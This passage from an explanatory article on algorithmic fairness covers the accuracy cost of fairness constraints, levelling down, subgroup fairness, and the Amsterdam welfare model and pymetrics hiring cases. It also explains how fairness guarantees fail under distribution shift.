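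Different measures of accuracy can move in opposite directions. When the lender refuses A's middle band, its accuracy falls from 79.5% to 76.5%, but the share of its loans that are repaid (its precision) rises from 76% to 83%. The correction would therefore look like an improvement in a study that measured only precision. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of places fixed, since precision and accuracy then rise and fall together.

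The dataset also makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues found the best trade-offs on COMPAS, where the two outcomes are almost equally common, and the worst on a bank dataset where 87% of clients have the same outcome. Optimized pre-processing was the best method in 77% of scenarios when they corrected COMPAS for sex, but never on the Adult or German data. In two of Cruz and Hardt's tests that included only black and white people, the most accurate model already had gaps of less than 1 point, so there was almost nothing to correct. On census income data, the loss of accuracy also varies with the income cut-off and the state. A developer therefore has to measure the loss on the institution's own data, using a well-tuned baseline and the accuracy metric that matters for the decision.

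### Who gains and who loses

Average accuracy does not show who a correction makes worse off. The next table compares several rules for the invented lender. In this example, a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it one unit, so the unconstrained cut-off is 0.5.

| Rule | Loans in A (repaid) | Loans in B (repaid) | Accuracy | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 700 (540) | 250 (180) | 79.5% | 490 |
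| Equalized odds: high band only | 400 (360) | 250 (180) | 76.5% | 430 |
| Equalized odds: high and middle bands | 700 (540) | 550 (270) | 73.5% | 370 |
| Demographic parity: most accurate rule | 400 (360) | 400 (225) | 73.5% | 370 |
| True positive rate of at least 75% in each group | 700 (540) | 400 (225) | 76.5% | 430 |

Maximising accuracy under equalized odds cuts A's true positive rate from 90% to 60%, and nobody in B gains a loan. The lender could satisfy the same constraint by accepting the middle band in both groups. Nobody would then lose a loan and 300 people in B would gain one, but profit would fall by another 60 units.

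A minimum true positive rate of 75% reduces the lender's profit by the same amount as the first rule. It leaves A's loans unchanged and adds 150 loans in B, 105 of which would default. Demographic parity gives B the same 150 extra loans but also takes 300 away from A. Those refusals make the two groups' acceptance rates equal but don't otherwise benefit B.

Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues applied adversarial debiasing to the real-world Adult data, the gap in true positive rates narrowed mainly because the model missed more high-earning men. Exact equalized odds is especially likely to narrow gaps this way when a score predicts better for some groups than for others. Cruz and Hardt explain that it can keep every group but one below its best accuracy, partly by making some decisions at random. In one of their examples, allowing error rates to differ by up to 5 points between groups made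 random decisions unnecessary.

### The objection to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down results from measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. Harming the better-off group narrows the gap as much as helping the worse-off group by the same amount. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers adopt the view that only equality matters without arguing for it.

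Their objection is strongest in medicine. In cancer screening, a lower true positive rate means the model misses more people who have cancer. If a hospital equalises the rates by missing more cancers in one group, patients in the other group are no better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. Levelling down also fails by the standards of several theories of distributive justice, including prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarianism, which aims for everyone to have enough.

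Sometimes a correction makes even the disadvantaged group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow et al., 2022) as evidence that fairness methods can narrow gaps by reducing performance in every group. Economists call such a result Pareto inefficient, because at least one group could do better without any other doing worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that bring the disadvantaged group no benefit. Their argument therefore applies to the lender, which can make as many loans as it likes, but not to the Kansas mental health programme. If a programme has 500 places, each place that a correction takes from one group goes to somebody in another.

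Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives a lender a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly. This argument applies only when worse predictions in group B cause the loss. The invented lender's bands already work equally well in both groups, so better predictions in B alone would not restore any loans in group A.

Some egalitarians would reply that a smaller gap is good in itself, even if nobody gains from it. One can accept this and still reject levelling down, because equality is rarely the only thing that matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, and that developers do not currently collect the evidence needed to justify it.

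As an alternative, they propose a minimum rate for every group, like the 75% in the table. The toolkit OxonFair can enforce such minimums. A minimum rate leaves part of the gap in place, and somebody has to decide how high to set it. It can also harm people who are given loans they cannot repay. But it requires the developer to state openly what each group is entitled to, which a limit on the gap does not.

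### Fairness without harm

A stricter standard rules out levelling down by definition. Under "fairness without harm", a corrected model h must satisfy

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

where R is a group's average loss, such as its error rate, and h₀ is the model from ordinary training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used this standard to test 12 methods on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and of skin lesions. They tuned every method thoroughly, along with the baseline.

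Most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably outperform well-tuned ordinary training. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of the training images, often improved both accuracy and fairness. Disparities also clearly depended on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and its learning rate, and less on the depth of the network. Large models that handle both images and text were more accurate on average but had disparities comparable to those of the specialised image models.

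Tan and colleagues already took the groups into account when they chose their baseline, though. They trained many models without a fairness constraint, noted the best accuracy any of them achieved for each group, and chose the model that came closest to both figures. A developer who picks the model with the best overall accuracy might get a worse result.

Under this definition, special methods also have little room to improve on a good baseline. The invented lender's unconstrained model is already as accurate as possible in both groups, so any change to its decisions raises the error rate in at least one of them. Fairness without harm is possible only if ordinary training has left some group with avoidable errors, which better features, more data or better training could reduce without harming the other groups.

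Error rates are not always a good measure of harm. The minimum-rate rule gives 150 more people in B a loan, but it raises B's error rate from 19% to 25%, so B counts as harmed under the standard. This makes sense for diagnosing skin cancer, where either kind of error can hurt the patient, but less sense for jobs or loans, where applicants usually want a yes.

### Groups the constraint leaves out

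A constraint protects only the groups it names. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each combination of group and sex, and accepts them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity between groups A and B and between men and women, but it accepts women in A and men in B a third as often as everyone else. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

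Checking every subgroup becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, which would leave about two of the lender's 2,000 applicants in each. Kearns and colleagues instead use a game like the one in the reductions method, in which an auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, weighted by subgroup size. This gives very small subgroups little protection, but their error rates would be too uncertain to enforce limits on anyway.

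A correction can also shift the burden to a group that nobody was checking, as happened to parents when Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model. When Xiao and colleagues tested Fair-SMOTE, correcting for one attribute nearly doubled the gap on another, which suggests that the problem can be serious. Chen and colleagues corrected for one attribute at a time, so their results do not show how often this happens.

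A developer who compares too few groups can miss large differences, even within a single attribute such as race. In Cruz and Hardt's test on income, the most accurate model's error rates differed by 16 percentage points between black and white people. When they compared four racial groups, the largest gap was 38 points.

Disparities are harder to reduce for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population in the Kansas data, and Rodolfa and colleagues' results varied more for them than for black people. Choosing the best model separately for each group made this worse, probably because the researchers had too few Hispanic cases to judge which model was best. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, separate models did about as well as a single model with group thresholds.

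Some newer methods, such as *FairRF* by d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), address several protected attributes at once. *FairRF* trains random forests, which average many decision trees. It searches for good model settings while flipping the recorded protected attributes of between 10% and 100% of the training cases. The search keeps a range of models with different trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates, so an institution can choose among them. In tests on 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the method made ordinary models significantly fairer with little change in predictive performance. It also outperformed the leading existing method on disparities between combined groups, such as those defined by both race and sex.

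## Two corrected models in real use

Nearly all of these results come from stored datasets, with corrected models tested on held-back records of the same kind. There is much less evidence from corrected models that affected real people. Two examples come from the city of Amsterdam, which reweighted a model for screening welfare applications, and pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. Both tried to remove disparities before relying on their models, but in both cases later data showed disparities that earlier tests had missed.

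### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. After the childcare benefits scandal, it also wanted to show that such a model could be fair.

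Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and likely proxies such as postcodes. It also dropped age after objections from a council that represents welfare recipients, but the council still opposed the project and in March 2022 called for it to end. The city's official description of the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, provides for one employee to check the flag, a second to investigate and a third to decide on the application.

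The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that a model trained on such records can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

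To compare groups, the city chose the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation harms the person, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It considered requiring flags to be wrong equally often in every group, which amounts to predictive parity. It rejected this measure as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. The choice mattered, because the first model looked unfair to different people under different measures:

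| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure, in the second row, equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and FPR its false positive rate. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were investigation-worthy. At those base rates, if the measure were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Even if the model met the city's standard exactly, a non-Dutch person with a faultless application would therefore run a higher risk of investigation than a Dutch person with one.

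The city tried the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

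The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, on the same principle as Kamiran and Calders. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct for sex or any other characteristic.

In the retest, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It also appeared to be about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, widened. So did the gap in how often a flag was wrong. A better model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

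### What went wrong in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to uncover a problem. The disparities had also reversed:

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
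|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, retest | Neither | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

There were probably too many investigations because the threshold was too low. The model was trained on data in which most cases were positive, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Wrong flags became much more common relative to missed cases, and a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

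The threshold is a weaker explanation for the reversed disparities. It could have contributed, because if two groups' scores are spread out differently, the threshold can affect which group is wrongly flagged more often. For example, a model might wrongly flag 2% of Dutch and 4% of non-Dutch applicants at a strict threshold, but 30% and 20% at a lenient one. However, if the city used the same threshold of 0.56 in the retest and the pilot, the threshold alone cannot explain why the results changed.

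Overcorrection doesn't fully explain the results either, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not corrected for sex. It might explain the new disadvantage of Dutch nationals, although the retest had shown no sign of it. Perhaps the 2023 applicants differed from those of 2021 and 2022, or investigators judged them by a different standard. It is also unclear whether the resemblance to the caseworkers' pattern is a coincidence.

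Chance may have played some part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, well within the range of chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, just significant at the usual 5% level.

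The outside analysis has its own limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign of manipulation. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce how it had originally split the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, though they supported the same conclusions.

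The totals covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood one at a time, so they could not show whether the model treated women with a migration background unfairly. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had raised the concern before the pilot that a model corrected for nationality might still do so. It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the manual screening, which made a comparison impossible.

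In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city put the project's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It returned to screening by caseworkers, having measured the disparities in their decisions but not corrected them.

### Pymetrics and the four-fifths rule

Employers that used pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and on average about 58% of applicants did. Employers probably rejected most of the others without a human review.

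Before releasing each model, Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact, the US legal term for a disparity that may warrant investigation. In a 2021 study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that Pymetrics had constrained them during training. The researcher Sarah Bana told HR Dive that the company also published audits of its recommendations as a whole to show that its tools had no measurable bias.

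*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths benchmark.

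The researchers then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to individual jobs. A position showed adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to be a likely result of chance. For the second condition they used the statistic

$$z = \frac{s_{top} - s_g}{SE}, \qquad SE^2 = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n_{top}} + \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n_g}$$

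Here s is a selection rate, n is a number of applicants, g is the group being compared, and "top" is the group with the highest selection rate. SE is the standard error of the difference, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 400 white applicants and 45% of 40 black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.8, so the position passes. With 80 black applicants and the same rates, z is 2.5 and the position fails.

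When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when many tests are run. It keeps false alarms to at most about 5% of the flagged positions, on average.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
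|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. Almost 40,000 applications from black applicants, 25.87% of their total, went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of black applicants applied to at least one such position. The share of applications affected is much larger than the share of positions affected, partly because a disparity is easier to detect where many people apply. Some positions with few applicants probably had equally large disparities that the test could not confirm.

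Few positions showed adverse impact against women (1.75%) or men (0.1%) as a whole. But when the tests combined race and sex, 43.8% of applications from black women and 35.4% of those from black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These tests compared each group with the most successful combination of race and sex, which is a more demanding standard than comparing races alone.

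### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with a vendor that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can even hide a disparity when no position favours black applicants, as in this invented example:

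| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Pooled | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.0 |

Black applicants do better overall only because more of them apply for the job that recommends more people. Something similar seems to have happened at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the positions with adverse impact had recommended black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from black applicants would have succeeded. That would have raised the pooled rate for black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate.

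A pooled test also has a legal weakness, since a vendor's record in warehouse hiring does not help an applicant rejected for a finance job. New York City still appears to allow this kind of pooling. Its hiring law, Local Law 144, requires bias audits, and the city's official example of the calculation seems to combine data from several employers.

### What the hiring data leave open

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it, which left 772 of the 1,746. The 82 positions found to be affected are therefore 10.6% of those tested and 4.7% of all positions. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data make them undercount the affected applicants and positions. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because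 employers that collected race data may differ from those that did not.

The racial categories are American, although the applicants came from many countries. Among the 46% of applicants whose country is known, roughly a third were in the United States and a seventh in India. "Asian" therefore covers people in very different labour markets, and the causes or legal meaning of a disparity against this group may vary by country.

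The data cannot show whether pymetrics' corrections worked, because they contain only the decisions of the models it released. Without the corrections, adverse impact might have affected 11% of positions or 40%. Testing this would require an unconstrained version of each model and its decisions on the same applicants. The study therefore has no baseline to support Stanford HAI's description of the tools as increasing racial bias. An earlier experiment with fictitious résumés found discrimination against distinctively black names at 7% of positions, but that isn't a suitable baseline either. Its applicants had similar qualifications, whereas pymetrics scored real people who differed in many ways.

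The data also do not include anyone's later job performance, so Bommasani and colleagues cannot tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

Testing each position separately also doesn't show the combined outcome for a person who applies for several. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them, so similar models often produced the same decision. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Part of the excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak candidate is likely to fail repeatedly under any selection method.

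### Comparing the two cases

The two organisations missed their disparities for different reasons. Amsterdam used the same measure for the same kind of decision throughout, but its result changed when new people applied. At pymetrics, researchers got a different result from the same decisions when they tested each position separately instead of averaging across jobs.

| | Smart Check | Pymetrics |
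|---|---|---|
| Correction | Reweighting by nationality | Constraints during training |
| Measure | Share of each group wrongly flagged | Impact ratio |
| True outcomes | Investigators' judgements | None |
| Reassuring test | Retest before the pilot | Pooled audits |
| Test that found disparities | Nearly 1,600 pilot applications | 4.2 million applications, position by position |

New applicants may have been part of the problem at pymetrics too. Before release, a vendor can test a model only on people who have already played the games, and those who later apply for a particular job may differ from them. The data do not show whether the company's models failed for this reason or had disparities from the start.

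Testing each position separately makes each group smaller, so disparities are harder to detect. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications. If the shares matched those in the overall data, about 86 of these (3.6%) came from applicants who reported being black and 342 (14.2%) from applicants who reported being white. At a white selection rate of 58.3%, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 would give a z of 1.95, just short of significance even before correcting for multiple tests. An employer could therefore pass the test for a typical position despite a disparity at the official benchmark. Pooling several years of applications for the same job would give a more reliable result without mixing in unrelated jobs, provided that neither the model nor the applicants had changed much.

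## Why a corrected model can fail in a new population

When Amsterdam tried its reweighted welfare model on new applicants, the disparities reversed. Any correction carries a similar risk because it balances rates that the developer measured in one population. The balance may not hold in a population that differs by region, year or hospital. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

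### What can change

Suppose the invented lender opens a branch in a new region and takes two corrected rules with it. The equalized-odds rule accepts the high band in both groups. The demographic-parity rule also accepts a random half of B's middle band. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Each kind could affect group B:

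- In a demographic shift, the sizes of the groups change. B might make up a tenth of applicants instead of half.
- In a label shift, base rates change. The share of B that repays might rise from 30% to 60%, while the bands sort B's repayers and defaulters as well as before.
- In a covariate shift, the features change, but people with the same features still have the same chance of repaying. B's high band might grow from 25% to 35% of the group and its low band shrink from 45% to 35%.
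- In a concept shift, the link between features and outcome changes. B's applicants might borrow mostly from relatives, so the credit bureau knows less about them, and half of the repayers in the high and middle bands drop one band.

| Change in group B | Equalized-odds rule: true positive rate, A / B | Equalized-odds rule: false positive rate, A / B | Demographic-parity rule: acceptance rate, A / B |
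|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 40% / 40% |
| Group size | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 40% / 40% |
| Base rate | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 40% / 55% |
| Features | 60% / 69% | 10% / 15% | 40% / 50% |
| Link to the outcome | 60% / 30% | 10% / 10% | 40% / 33% |

A change in group sizes alone does not affect demographic parity or equalized odds, because both compare rates calculated within each group. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions for these measures to carry over to a new population. Demographic parity carries over if each group has the same mix of features as before. Equalized odds carries over if that mix is the same among each group's real positives and among its real negatives.

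Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds is always the safer choice. Suppose B's applicants fall into the same bands as before, but the repayment rate in the high band drops from 72% to 50%. The demographic-parity rule still accepts 40% of each group. Under the equalized-odds rule, B's true positive rate falls from 60% to 51% and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 17%. Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts combine several kinds of change.

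### When only base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in which base rates change by different amounts in different groups. Their result follows from the formula that explained the acceptance rates after reweighing,

$$AR = p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR$$

where AR is a group's acceptance rate and p its base rate. The true positive rate depends only on how the model scores real positives, and the false positive rate only on how it scores real negatives. If neither set of scores changes, both rates stay the same whatever happens to p. A model that satisfied equalized odds or equal opportunity before the shift therefore still does.

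B's acceptance rate changes with p, the share of B who repay. Under the demographic-parity rule, B has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. When 30% of B repay, the rule accepts 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40% of B. When 60% repay, it accepts 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%. A's acceptance rate stays at 40%, so the same rule now produces a 15-point gap.

When the base rate rises by one point, the acceptance rate rises by TPR − FPR, which is half a point here. This difference is larger for a more accurate model, so its acceptance rate changes more with the base rate. If the model made no errors, its acceptance rate would rise by a full point.

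Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if

$$(p'_A - p_A)(TPR_A - FPR_A) = (p'_B - p_B)(TPR_B - FPR_B)$$

where p′ is the new base rate. For the lender, TPR − FPR is 50 points in both groups, so the base rates would have to change by the same number of points. Asiaee and Aryan remark that proportional changes would also preserve parity, but this contradicts their own theorem. If both base rates rose by half, to 90% in A and 45% in B, the rule would accept 55% of A and 47.5% of B.

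Predictive parity can change too. Before the shift, 90% of accepted applicants in A and 72% in B repay under the equalized-odds rule. After B's base rate doubles, 90% repay in both groups, so the shift happens to remove this disparity.

A rule that still satisfies equalized odds may no longer be a good rule. In the new region, 60% of applicants in group B's middle band would repay, but the lender still refuses everyone in that band. The rule is 72% accurate in each group, whereas accepting the high and middle bands would give 78%.

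The assumption behind these results fits a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. It fits credit less well, because a local economic boom that helps people repay their loans probably also raises their incomes and credit scores.

### Evidence from US states

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey for every state from 2014 to 2018. For one task, the researchers trained boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 and corrected the models for demographic parity by race. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Learned representations narrowed the gap between groups by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others.

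Models trained on data from one US state were tested in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap could each go up or down, and models with thresholds set for parity in their home state often lost parity in other states. A developer could not have predicted these changes from the home state's data.

Changes over time had less effect. A national model from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, with or without a correction. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) found that states in the same survey differed mainly in features such as working hours, type of employer and race. Within states over time, the share of people earning above $50,000 changed more than the features did.

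The stable gap is puzzling because changes in base rates usually disturb demographic parity. Perhaps incomes rose by similar amounts in each racial group, which would leave parity roughly intact. The gap may also have changed in individual states without much effect on the national average. Chen and colleagues show that reusing a state's 2014 model in 2018 could widen the gap between men and women.

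The accuracy lost to a correction also depends on how the outcome is defined. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the Adult data with actual incomes and varied the cut-off for a high income between $6,000 and about $70,000. Corrections reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000 than near the usual $50,000. In 1994, 76% of the whole population, 88% of black people and 89% of women had incomes below $50,000. A model therefore predicts a high income for few people in any group, and a correction has few decisions to change. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the Adult data by 2021, and the small accuracy losses many of them found may not apply to tasks where the outcomes are more evenly split.

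A developer serving a whole country must also decide whether to correct one national model or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two options, setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise the acceptance rates of black and white people.

| | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Remaining gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
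| A model for each state | 82.8% | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The state models were a point more accurate than the national model both before and after correction. Correction reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points for both the state and national models. The remaining gaps are national averages, so they don't show whether the national model treated both groups equally within each state.

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used the 2019 survey and divided people into white, black and other racial groups. Their corrected models combined reweighing with a training penalty on dependence between race and the prediction. They trained one model on each state, tested it on all the other states, and measured the gaps in error rates.

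The corrected models had smaller gaps than the uncorrected ones, but their performance still varied widely from place to place. The gap between white people and the "other" group was larger than the gap between white and black people. This may be partly because "other" combines very different populations, such as Native Hawaiians, Alaska Natives and Asian Americans, and its make-up differs by state.

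A corrected national model usually had smaller gaps than the state models, but its gaps between white and black people were unusually large in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Montana's result means little, because the data include only 20 black people there. The data include more than 1,500 black people in each of Missouri, Indiana and Arkansas, so the gaps there are much less likely to be due to chance.

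Ghodsi and colleagues suggest comparing a new place's population with the training data before using a model there. They measure the distance between the average features of the two. The national model generally had smaller gaps between groups in states that resembled the country as a whole, but similarity between individual states predicted the gaps poorly. North Carolina was closest to the other states overall, yet its gaps in false positive and false negative rates added up to 0.35. The total was 0.30 in Massachusetts, the most distant state, and 0.17 in Idaho, a state in the middle. The distance also doesn't take outcomes into account, so it cannot detect a concept shift.

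### Evidence from health care

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 American cases. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 point on new American cases and almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They had not applied a fairness correction, but one would have seemed unnecessary from the American results alone.

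To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then compared the datasets one variable at a time. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. To compare diagnoses, for example, the researchers weighted the cases so that age and sex had the same distribution in both countries. Even after this weighting, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency, and the images differed too. Because age, diagnoses and images had all shifted, none of the conditions for fairness to transfer held.

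A model can fail on a new population even within the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues also predicted which intensive-care patients at a Boston medical centre would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on general, surgical and trauma units and tested it on heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, so checking only its size would have missed a change in which groups the model worked less well for. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those it worked less well for in the training units, but among those it worked better for in the heart units.

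### Calculating the possible loss in advance

If a developer can say how far a population might shift, Chen and colleagues can put an upper limit on the resulting disparity. For demographic parity between two groups whose base rates change, the limit is

$$\text{Gap}_{new} \le \text{Gap}_{old} + b_A\,|TPR_A - FPR_A| + b_B\,|TPR_B - FPR_B|$$

where b is the largest change expected in a group's base rate. If the lender expects no change in A and at most 30 points in B, the limit is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, exactly the gap that opened. If A's base rate could also change by 30 points, the limit would be 30 points. The gap would be that large if one base rate rose and the other fell, but if both rose by 30 points it would stay at zero.

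For a covariate shift, each group instead adds

$$\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega)}$$

where β is the group's old acceptance rate and ω is the new share of people with given features divided by the old share. This gives 12 points for the covariate shift in the lender's table, where the actual gap was 10 points. Groups with acceptance rates near 50% are the most exposed.

To use these formulas, the developer has to guess the size of the shift and know its type. Chen and colleagues warn that the limits for different types of shift cannot simply be combined when several things change at once. On the survey data, the limit for changes over time was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the limit for demographic parity was useful only for some thresholds.

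Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose an audit that searches for the worst disparity in any population within a set distance of the sample. In the simplest version, each person's features can change by at most δ. Only people within δ of the boundary between yes and no can then get a different decision. For demographic parity, the worst gap is at most

$$|\text{measured gap}| + \frac{\text{share of people within } \delta \text{ of the boundary}}{\text{share of people in the smaller group}}$$

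Suppose the measured gap is 2 points and 1% of applicants are that close to the boundary. With two equal groups, the limit is 2 + 1/0.5 = 4 points. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the limit is 2 + 1/0.05 = 22 points. This makes it hard to use the audit to certify a model as fair to a small minority, even if the model treats that minority well.

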